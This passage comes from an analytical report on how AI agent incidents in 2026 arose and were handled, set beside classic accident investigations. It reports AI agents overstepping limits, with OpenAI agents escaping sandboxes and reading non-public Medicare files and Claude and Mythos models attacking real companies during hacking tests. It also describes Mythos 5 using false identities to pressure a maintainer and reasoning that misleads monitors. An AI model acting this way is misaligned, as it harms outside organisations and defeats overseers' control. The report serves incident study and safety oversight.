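Another incident, which tested a different part of the response, had already happened in June. An OpenAI agent was looking for statistics on Australian government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it could not get them by the normal route, it got into non-public parts of a website that publishes Medicare statistics and read internal files. It did not reach individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*.

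This agent had an ordinary research task, so stronger isolation of hacking tests would not have stopped it. OpenAI's wider monitoring might have stopped it, because the company says it aims to cover every job in which a model uses tools.

OpenAI knew about the access by mid-August at the latest. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, nearly four weeks later. In between, on 26 August, it published the report promising to clarify who would coordinate notices to affected parties.

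Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him calling the response "not good enough". He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

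That admission makes the four weeks more serious. Hugging Face found its own intruder and could change its passwords, but Services Australia could not protect itself from a weakness it did not know about, and only OpenAI was known to have the information. The 30-minute limits govern how quickly OpenAI's staff must act internally, but set no deadline for telling anyone outside the company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that a disclosure policy OpenAI published on 16 September commits it to err towards openness even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. Other AI companies have also disclosed agent incidents weeks or months late.

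OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. This review will find incidents that the old monitoring missed, including some from before July, so a rising total would not by itself show that the new controls are failing.

### The escape of 20 September

The September incident is a fairer test because it came after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run escaped its sandbox through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in.

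If that is right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing. Its response was still slow. The new rules allow 30 minutes for the notice and 30 for the decision, so staff who used all of that time would have paused the run after an hour. It is unclear whether OpenAI rated the alert severe enough for the rules to apply. An automatic stop would have removed the need for a quick decision, but in August OpenAI had described that tool as unfinished and only for tests.

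About five days later, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the timing to a disclosure hours earlier that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The Straits Times instead attributes the pause to the configuration error. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

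Condon counts this as the company's second halt in three months. The first came after the Hugging Face breach. On 25 July, five days after making the connection, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model most involved in the breach, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. In both cases, OpenAI's leaders were able to stop valuable work once they had decided to, but the decision took days and the agents had done damage within hours.

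The September pause lasted about six days. Before restarting, OpenAI cut the training environment off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of it. It had not reported doing anything similar before the 7 July restart. The agents found previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these included ways to escape strengthened sandboxes, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

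These were the same three failures as in July, and they occurred in an environment that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening. The company fixed the weaknesses its agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

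## AI safety tests run by outside evaluators in 2026

AI companies often pay outside evaluators to test a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. Evaluators bring scenarios the company might not have built and give a second opinion on the results. In several of these tests in 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that were not involved.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to the break-ins. Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, had built the environments for all six. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

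OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their sandbox. Claude's test environment had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about, so Claude did not need to escape.

### Six runs that reached real targets

In each test, Claude's task was to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden flag. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

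- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public code library. Fifteen real systems ran the package in less than an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
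- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had run the models without their usual classifiers. The environment's isolation was therefore almost the only thing protecting outsiders.

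### Who was supposed to check the connection

Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic supplied the instruction that told Claude it was offline. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that the company made internet access available unintentionally, and that some of its tests need controlled access to be realistic. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers. Neither company has explained how the misunderstanding arose, though perhaps staff at each thought the other had settled the question of internet access.

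Neither account names a person or team responsible for confirming that the environment was offline before a test began. Anthropic says only that both companies could have checked the connection, monitored the tests live and reviewed more of the records. This was a supervision gap, because each company could assume that the other was checking.

Before the first run, a technician could have done a simple check by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Like the midpoint shunt that Metro's technicians left out, this test shows directly whether the safeguard works.

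### Three months in the transcripts

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on Thursday 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By Friday it had identified all three incidents.

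The evidence had therefore been available for about three months, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look. Some of it was obvious, because in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real.

Reviewing a sample was unlikely to reveal the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5 per cent of those runs, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

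1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ ≈ 0.26

In the invented example from the Uber case, the same 5 per cent sample had a 78 per cent chance of catching an operator who used his phone on half his shifts. Random checks are good at finding common misconduct but poor at finding rare events. Anthropic has not published the size of its sample.

Irregular gives two further reasons why the attacks were hard to spot. They usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attack activity anyway. These reasons fairly explain why a program struggles to judge an agent's behaviour, but they are a weaker excuse for missing the open connection. In a test that is supposed to be offline, one successful connection to an outside website proves that the setup is wrong, whatever the agent was trying to do.

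The evaluators probably also had little time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and deliver its results. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. If the usual deadline applied, the longest run would have taken about half to 70 per cent of the available time before anyone could read how it ended.

### The incident that the first search missed

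Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation group that had helped review OpenAI's breach. They recorded a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. Irregular had built that test environment too. The incident went undetected for about seven months.

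Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the July search, although it depends on one Claude model detecting misconduct by another.

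According to Anthropic's summary of the January incident, the model broke into outside systems "after being unable to abort its task". If so, the agent had tried to give up, but the test's designers had apparently not provided a working way for it to do so. Unlike the earlier cases, which raised the question of whether a technician or an operator could stop the system, this one concerns whether the agent itself could stop. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others, so the explanation may change.

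### One contractor, several laboratories

Models from OpenAI and Meta had also broken into outside organisations while Irregular was testing them, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August.

| Company | How it learned of the problem | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| Irregular | From Anthropic, 27 July | August |
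| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | By 7 August |

Anthropic and OpenAI each published six days after learning of their incidents. OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 attack. OpenAI (2026) says its model was told it had no internet access, mistook a real website for a fictional target with the same name, and operated the site using credentials it had found.

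A contractor can spread one fault to several customers because it builds a scenario once and runs it for each of them. Irregular had chosen a company name that matched a real web domain and had left the connection open. It says that different models attacked that domain, which was poorly protected. Each laboratory presumably saw only its own models' results and had no reason to suspect that competitors' models were attacking the same victim. An outside evaluator should give a laboratory an independent check, but when three laboratories rely on the same evaluator, a single mistake can affect all three, which is known as a common-cause failure.

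A shared evaluator can also pass warnings between its customers. OpenAI heard within two days of Anthropic telling Irregular. But Anthropic had waited from Friday until Monday to tell Irregular and the victims, so OpenAI heard five days after Anthropic's discovery. Any laboratory still using a faulty environment would have been exposed in the meantime. If one customer had discovered and reported the open connection in January, Irregular could have protected the others months before the attacks.

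Irregular argues that the public disclosures all concern "the same underlying issue" and are not materially separate incidents. It also says the issue came from a single scenario. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three July incidents, and Irregular's account mainly examines the one with the matching name. Incidents that affect different victims are separate even if they share a cause.

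Irregular attributes the matching name to human oversight, notes that the domain was not widely known, and warns that new domains can appear after a test is written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, points out that these explanations imply different failures. Rechecking names before every run, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would help most if the domain was new, but if staff missed an existing one, Irregular would need a better search.

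Woodward also objects that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody as responsible for the repairs and offered no criteria by which outsiders could verify them. The Record points out that Irregular also did not give a total number of incidents. Irregular says it disabled the affected test, reviewed the logs, made sure the victims were told and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

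### The UK institute's deliberate connection

While Anthropic was tracing an accidental connection, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking tests with internet access deliberately enabled so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also arranged for the developers' classifiers to be switched off.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

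In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but conceded that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

AISI's general security system monitored its network for unusual outgoing data, but nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time. On the morning of 28 July, the system flagged traffic that one agent had sent through an anonymising network. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had taken more than five hours to begin stopping its tests after the alert of 19 July.

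The quick response came as much as three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI was also lucky that the agent sent its traffic by an unusual route, which triggered the alert. If the agent had used an ordinary route, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI understood the setup. It had weighed the risk of open internet access with earlier models, judged it acceptable and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This resembles the drift Rasmussen described, except that the danger grew while the procedure stayed the same. AISI also had a recent reason to reconsider, because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, four days before these runs began.

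The task instructions were another factor. A mistake in some of them led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, although agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack but, as OpenAI explains, did not specify how agents could use the internet.

AISI published its findings a week after the alert. It plans to restrict internet access unless staff can justify it, monitor tests live, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour.

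### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. Claude had said repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what Claude believed. Anthropic withdrew that claim in a reassessment on 9 September and now attributes the attacks to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

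The strongest evidence comes from Mythos 5, which researchers reran from points in the original transcript after editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real did little to change the model's actions, though it acknowledged more often that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the preceding reasoning were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

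The most reassuring part of the July account was that the internal research model stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. When researchers reran the model from that turn, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of attempts.

In a later analysis of the UK tests, Anthropic replayed the open-source attack from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

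An open connection explains how Claude reached real companies, but not fully why it attacked them. Anthropic attributes the attacks partly to a training decision. It had built some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was blocked, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. In tests, the version without them behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. That version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company also had doubts about the exercises because weak evidence suggested that they made models lazy.

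Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, a copy of Mythos 5 trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment used a broader set of exercises than the one Anthropic had removed, so it cannot show how much the original decision mattered. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

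The decision looks reasonable given the evidence available at the time, which came from Anthropic's own tests. The company admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, respectively.

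Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct in believing they were in a simulation. Still, a fault that appears in four runs out of five is easy to find with the right test, and Anthropic did not have that test until outsiders had been harmed.

### New rules for evaluators

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed with a new monitor. If an agent tries to probe or leave its environment, the monitor blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

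Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each one.
- Before the test, have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model which systems and actions it must avoid.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

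Under the rules, evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction is still useful, but the statement is false and may lead the model to treat a real company as part of the test.

These measures address what went wrong, and live monitoring does not depend on anybody choosing the right transcript to review. But the published rules do not specify who verifies the isolation, or how Anthropic will know that an evaluator has put it in place. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its contractors without describing it.

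Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but its tests of several monitors also showed that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about half. OpenAI's new monitoring also relies on agents' written reasoning, so it could have a similar weakness.

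Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of an effort that began in April, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. News reports such as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the move among the company's responses, but Anthropic was already devoting substantial resources to security while the attacks were happening. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote, especially those run by third parties. Those tests ran outside Anthropic's own systems, which the engineers had concentrated on protecting.

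### The outside review

By September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and question employees, who may share confidential information. This investigation is broader than the review of OpenAI's breach. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI also intends to have METR review its July tests.

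METR's findings on the incidents do not appear to have been published by early November. It has released two other reports on Anthropic that could be mistaken for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a company document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the other report, dated 5 November, covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the incident investigation.

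METR also tests AI agents, so it checked its own records for the same problem. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a fuller account. An initial scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did with the January incident.

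## How well an organisational cause can be proved

After the Metro collision, investigators could show directly that the test Metro had neglected would have exposed the faulty track circuit. Most organisational causes are harder to prove, because nobody can rerun the Uber crash with a second operator in the car, or find out what OpenAI's on-call staff would have advised on 27 June under different rules.

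Claims about upstream causes face four objections. Warnings look clearer after an accident than they did before it. Many organisations with the same defects have no accident. Investigators tend to find what their method is designed to find. And an upstream cause can be used to excuse the person who made the mistake.

### Warnings that look clear afterwards

An investigator who knows how an accident happened also knows which warning mattered, but staff at the time had to pick it out from everything else they saw. The faulty circuit's alarms would have reached Metro's controllers among about 8,000 others that week.

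The best reply to the charge of hindsight is evidence that somebody recognised the danger before the accident. Metro's engineers knew by June 2005 that a circuit could pass the old test and still miss a train, which is why they wrote a new one. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Knight's 97 emails are weaker evidence, since nobody has established whether staff had received harmless ones before.

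An investigator could also directly test whether a warning was clear at the time. Reviewers would receive the records of ten similar days and try to pick out the one that ended in an accident. If they did no better than chance, the warning was probably not clear.

### Defects that every organisation has

Reason emphasised that latent conditions exist in all organisations, according to *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a later account of his work. This is a problem for anyone who traces causes far back from an accident, because an investigator who looks for long enough will find a bad decision behind any accident, and might have found the same decision at a company that never had an accident.

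Suppose 1,000 warehouses use driverless forklifts, 600 of them have an overdue repair, and ten have a serious accident in a year. Investigators visit the ten and find an overdue repair at six. This does not link overdue repairs to accidents, because the accident rate is 1 per cent both among warehouses with an overdue repair (6 in 600) and among the others (4 in 400). If the investigators had found overdue repairs at nine of the ten, the rates would be 1.5 and 0.25 per cent, a sixfold difference. They cannot interpret either result unless they know how many of the other 990 warehouses have overdue repairs.

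The objection does not show that common defects are harmless. Even in the second version, 98.5 per cent of the warehouses with overdue repairs have no accident that year. But if the overdue repairs themselves explain the difference, doing them all would prevent seven or eight of the ten accidents. A cause can make an accident much more likely even though usually no accident follows, which is also why managers come to think it is safe.

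### Does a distant cause excuse the operator?

*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) distinguishes causing an outcome from deserving blame for it and from being legally liable for it. In one example, engineers train a self-driving car on a database of more than 100,000 road-sign pictures, some wrongly labelled, and the car fails to recognise a stop sign. The people who compiled the database contributed to the accident, but they never expected anyone to use it for something so dangerous. The engineers who chose it may deserve the blame instead.

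On this view, an investigator can find that Uber's decisions contributed to Herzberg's death without excusing Vasquez for looking away from the road, because the two findings answer different questions.

Tracing an accident to organisational causes can also excuse managers. Ryan Conmy and colleagues discuss the "problem of many hands", where it may be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result of a decision because many people in a complex organisation contributed to it. A finding of "poor safety culture" makes this worse because it applies to everyone. A more specific finding, such as that the head of operations also had to act as safety manager without experience of the job, at least identifies a decision that somebody made.

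### Do analysts using HFACS agree?

Two people who apply a method to the same facts should reach similar results if the method is to prove anything. In the doctoral dissertation *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) tested this with 125 people with similar training. They sorted 95 causes from real accident and incident reports into the 19 HFACS categories. Ergai checked whether they agreed with one another and, in a second session, with their own earlier answers.

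Agreement was acceptable overall, and higher for the four broad levels than for the 19 categories. But five categories fell below the minimum standard on both comparisons: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation. Three of the four supervision categories were therefore unreliable. Analysts could usually agree that supervision had failed, but they were much less consistent about how it had failed.

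In the journal version, published under the same title, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) call HFACS "a reliable method". Scott Shappell, who helped to create HFACS, co-wrote the paper. The test was also easier than real work. Ergai and colleagues recruited participants from two-day training workshops and gave them exactly five causes for each category, so nobody had to find the causes first.

Researchers reviewing other studies have disputed what counts as agreement. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable levels of reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter to the journal that eight of the 14 had not specifically examined reliability. By his count, five of the remaining six had found HFACS unreliable, and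 the one favourable study used only two analysts.

Three of the disputed papers examined a military version of HFACS with about 147 additional, very detailed codes. Burnham argued that analysts using it appeared to agree mainly because they all rejected codes that obviously did not apply. Suppose, for example, that two analysts each choose five of the 147 codes for an accident, and only one code is on both lists. They both reject 138 codes and both accept one, so they agree on 139 of 147, or 95 per cent. A measure called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In this example, kappa is only about 0.17.

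Shappell replied to Burnham that users added the detailed codes, which "are not HFACS". He is right that a failure to agree on 147 codes does not discredit the 19 categories. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues report kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 for three trained analysts using HFACS, although the analysts were classifying observations from operating theatres, not accidents. According to Burnham, the US Air Force stopped coding two classes of ground accident in October 2015 because its analysts could not apply the military version reliably.

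### Why deeper investigations find more supervision failures

HFACS statistics would not measure how often supervisors cause accidents even if analysts agreed perfectly. Shappell explains in his reply that analysts have seldom used HFACS during the original investigation. They usually apply it afterwards, to causes that others have already identified. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, for example, covers 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. If investigators in 1978 did not ask about supervision, an analyst reading their files decades later cannot tell whether it failed.

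Suppose supervisors contributed to 60 of 100 accidents and interviewing them always reveals this. Investigators who interview the supervisors after 20 accidents chosen at random can expect to attribute 12 of the 100 to supervision, while those who interview them after 80 can expect to attribute 48. The share quadruples even though supervision was the same in both cases.

Stanton and colleagues published an HFACS analysis of the Tempe crash in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. They listed 12 failures, of which three, or 25 per cent, concerned supervision or the organisation. The NTSB's findings would add at least four more: Uber removed the second operator, its managers seldom looked at the videos, it had no safety plan, and it kept nine operators who had broken its phone policy. Adding these four would raise the share to seven of 16, or 44 per cent.

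Some of the original entries are also open to argument. Stanton and colleagues classified the operator's excessive workload as inadequate supervision, but another analyst could classify it as planned inappropriate operations. They also recorded Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour as a failure to correct a problem, a category that Shappell and Wiegmann reserve for problems the supervisor already knew about.

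### Eight methods applied to one crash

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with seven other methods. The same people used the same evidence each time, so the differences between the analyses come mostly from the methods.

| Method | What it found at Tempe | How far upstream it went |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline (STEP) | The order of events from 9:14 p.m. | The disabled Volvo braking |
| Bow-tie, a diagram of threats and defences | Six threats and the defences that failed to stop them | Uber's training and engineering |
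| Fault tree | Three conditions that together produced the collision: where Herzberg crossed, the disabled braking and the operator's late reaction | Uber's eight-hour shifts and engineering |
| FRAM, which looks for variation in normal work | Seven of 13 functions did not work as expected | The disabled braking |
| EAST, which maps tasks, information and contacts | Faults in nine of 16 tasks, eight of 26 items of information and five of 19 people or devices | The disabled braking |
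| HFACS | 12 failures on four levels | Uber as an organisation |
| Leveson's control model (STAMP–CAST) | Failures at every level, mainly of control | Governments, standards bodies and Volvo |
| AcciMap | A network of decisions leading to the crash | Governments, standards bodies and commercial competition |

An investigator who drew only the timeline would probably recommend changes to the car and the operator's behaviour. Stanton and colleagues, who used AcciMap, also recommended new laws, permits for road tests and a second operator. Neither list is wrong, but a reader who saw only one might not realise that the method had left out parts of the problem.

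None of the eight analyses mentions that Uber's managers rarely reviewed the videos of operators. The NTSB had not yet published that fact, and diagramming the accident could not have revealed it.

Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap, but the comparison slightly favoured it because one set of criteria came from its inventor, Rasmussen. The three specialists who scored the methods, including Stanton, rated the evidence for AcciMap's reliability as only medium. AcciMap has no standard categories, so its results depend on the analyst's judgement and are difficult to combine across many accidents.

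AcciMap also shows why a search for higher-level causes needs a stopping point. The highest entries in the Tempe analysis are the lack of international and national standards for automated driving. Nobody knows what such standards would have required, whether Uber would have followed them, or whether they would have put a second person in the car. An investigator can make a far better case about Uber's decision to remove the second operator, because Uber had used two until a few months before the crash, so the alternative is known. The search can sensibly stop when the investigator can no longer describe a realistic alternative decision and its probable effect.

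An analysis that stops too early can miss organisational causes. Ryan Conmy and colleagues drew a new bow-tie diagram using the full NTSB report. It explicitly identified roles for Uber, the operator and the emergency services, but left out the regulators and the company directors who were pressing for results. They explain that a bow-tie shows the defences that exist, so an analyst would not normally include oversight that nobody had set up.

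Ryan Conmy and colleagues then listed the role responsible for each of the NTSB's 17 findings. They marked 11 findings as causal contributions and attributed six of these to Uber, three to regulators or lawmakers, one to the operator and one to Herzberg. These counts do not measure shares of responsibility, because the researchers did not judge the size of each contribution, and splitting one failing into two would change the totals.

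### Five kinds of risk at Uber

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) built his categories from the evidence on Tempe instead of an existing list. He analysed 48 sources (18 NTSB documents, seven from Uber and 23 press reports) and sorted what he found into five domains.

- *Structural* risks come from the way parts of a system depend on one another. When the software failed to classify Herzberg, it also could not predict her path, and so did not brake.
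- *Organisational* risks include missing supervision, expertise and regulation.
- *Technological* risks come from the design and limits of the machine, such as the software's habit of discarding an object's previous positions.
- *Epistemic* risks are gaps in what people know about the system. Uber reportedly took days to review serious near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.
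- *Cultural* risks come from shared values and assumptions, such as a belief that a person can watch a reliable machine for hours.

Macrae's most useful contribution is to connect the domains, which overlap. According to press reports he cites, Uber's managers focused on how many miles its cars drove themselves, which influenced the move to one operator. In November 2017 Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for passengers. A few days later it removed the software's ability to brake in an emergency.

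Uber had given the NTSB different reasons, namely the simpler tablet and the danger of false alarms. Both accounts could be true, since violent false braking is both dangerous and unpleasant for passengers, but they call for different remedies. Uber needed better sensors and software if engineers were worried about false alarms, and also needed to change managers' targets if managers wanted smoother rides. The order of events is suggestive, but an investigator would need the emails or minutes recording the decision to prove why it was made.

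Other press reports suggest the danger was visible at the time. In the three weeks before the crash, the software reportedly needed a person to take over every one to three miles. An experienced manager had warned that Uber had too few staff to review incidents from all the cars it was running. Staff who thought the cars were unsafe had no authority to ground them.

Macrae calls his framework provisional. He developed it from a single crash, so it was bound to fit that crash. To answer the objection about common defects, somebody would have to apply the framework to companies that tested similar cars without killing anyone, and see whether they had fewer of those defects.

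### What an experiment can add

Comparing companies can mislead because managers who postpone repairs may also neglect training, so a higher accident rate at their warehouses would not prove that the postponed repairs contributed. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a regulator could inspect only 500 of 1,000 warehouses and chose them by lottery, the two groups should be similar in everything except the inspections. If the inspected warehouses then had clearly fewer injuries, that would be strong evidence that inspections prevent them.

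Serious accidents are usually too rare to show a difference between two groups. With ten a year, each group would have about five, and a fall from five to three could easily be chance. The regulator would have to count minor injuries or near misses instead, and assume that whatever prevents those also prevents serious accidents.

The complacency experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues used a similar approach on a small scale, varying only the automation. They are better evidence about cause than any accident report in these cases, although they concern people doing a simulated task, not a company's staffing decisions.

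After an AI incident, investigators can run the same model again, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, whereas they could not repeatedly put Vasquez back in the same situation. But rerunning a model shows only how the model behaves, not why a manager approved the test or why on-call staff let it continue.

### Records for an AI agent investigation

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what developers should record so that outsiders can find the causes of an incident. It groups causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and available tools; and "cognitive errors", meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

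Ezell and colleagues use a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show why public information is often not enough to prove a cause. Researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Its activity logs and written reasoning might settle this, though Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

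Their proposals cover the agent thoroughly. They base their categories partly on HFACS but leave out its levels for supervision and organisation. An investigator looking for a cause at those levels would need several records that are not on their list.

| Question | Record needed | Proposed by Ezell and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool use, with times | Yes |
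| Can investigators reproduce it? | The exact model version, settings and state of its tools | Yes |
| What could the agent reach, and who allowed it? | Permissions, how the agent obtained them, and who approved each change | Partly: access, but not approval |
| Who was watching, and how much did they have to watch? | Staff rosters and the number of agents or approvals per person | No |
| What happened to each alert? | When it arrived, who opened it and how they closed it | No |
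| Why did nobody stop the agent? | The decision to continue, who made it, what they knew and their reasons | No |

At Amazon, the approval history would show who gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected", and whether anybody had reviewed them since.

Companies would also have to keep these records for uneventful days. Suppose on-call staff dismissed an alert an hour before an incident. If they had already dismissed 200 identical, harmless alerts that month, the decision looks reasonable and the main problem was the alert. If it was the only alert of its kind, the decision is harder to defend. A company that saves records only after something goes wrong cannot make this comparison, so its critics have no answer to the objections about hindsight and common defects.

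Whether a cause can be proved also depends on how long a company keeps its records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, unnoticed for seven months, the evidence would have been deleted under a 30-day limit. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

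Complete records can expose private information, and Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about legal liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully. A company's lawyers would especially dislike a log of decisions not to act, because it would identify the people who had a chance to prevent the harm. But the log can also protect those people by preserving what they knew at the time. One sentence written on 27 June could have recorded the reason for the advice OpenAI's staff gave that day, which the company has still not published.

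## Who checks the monitors

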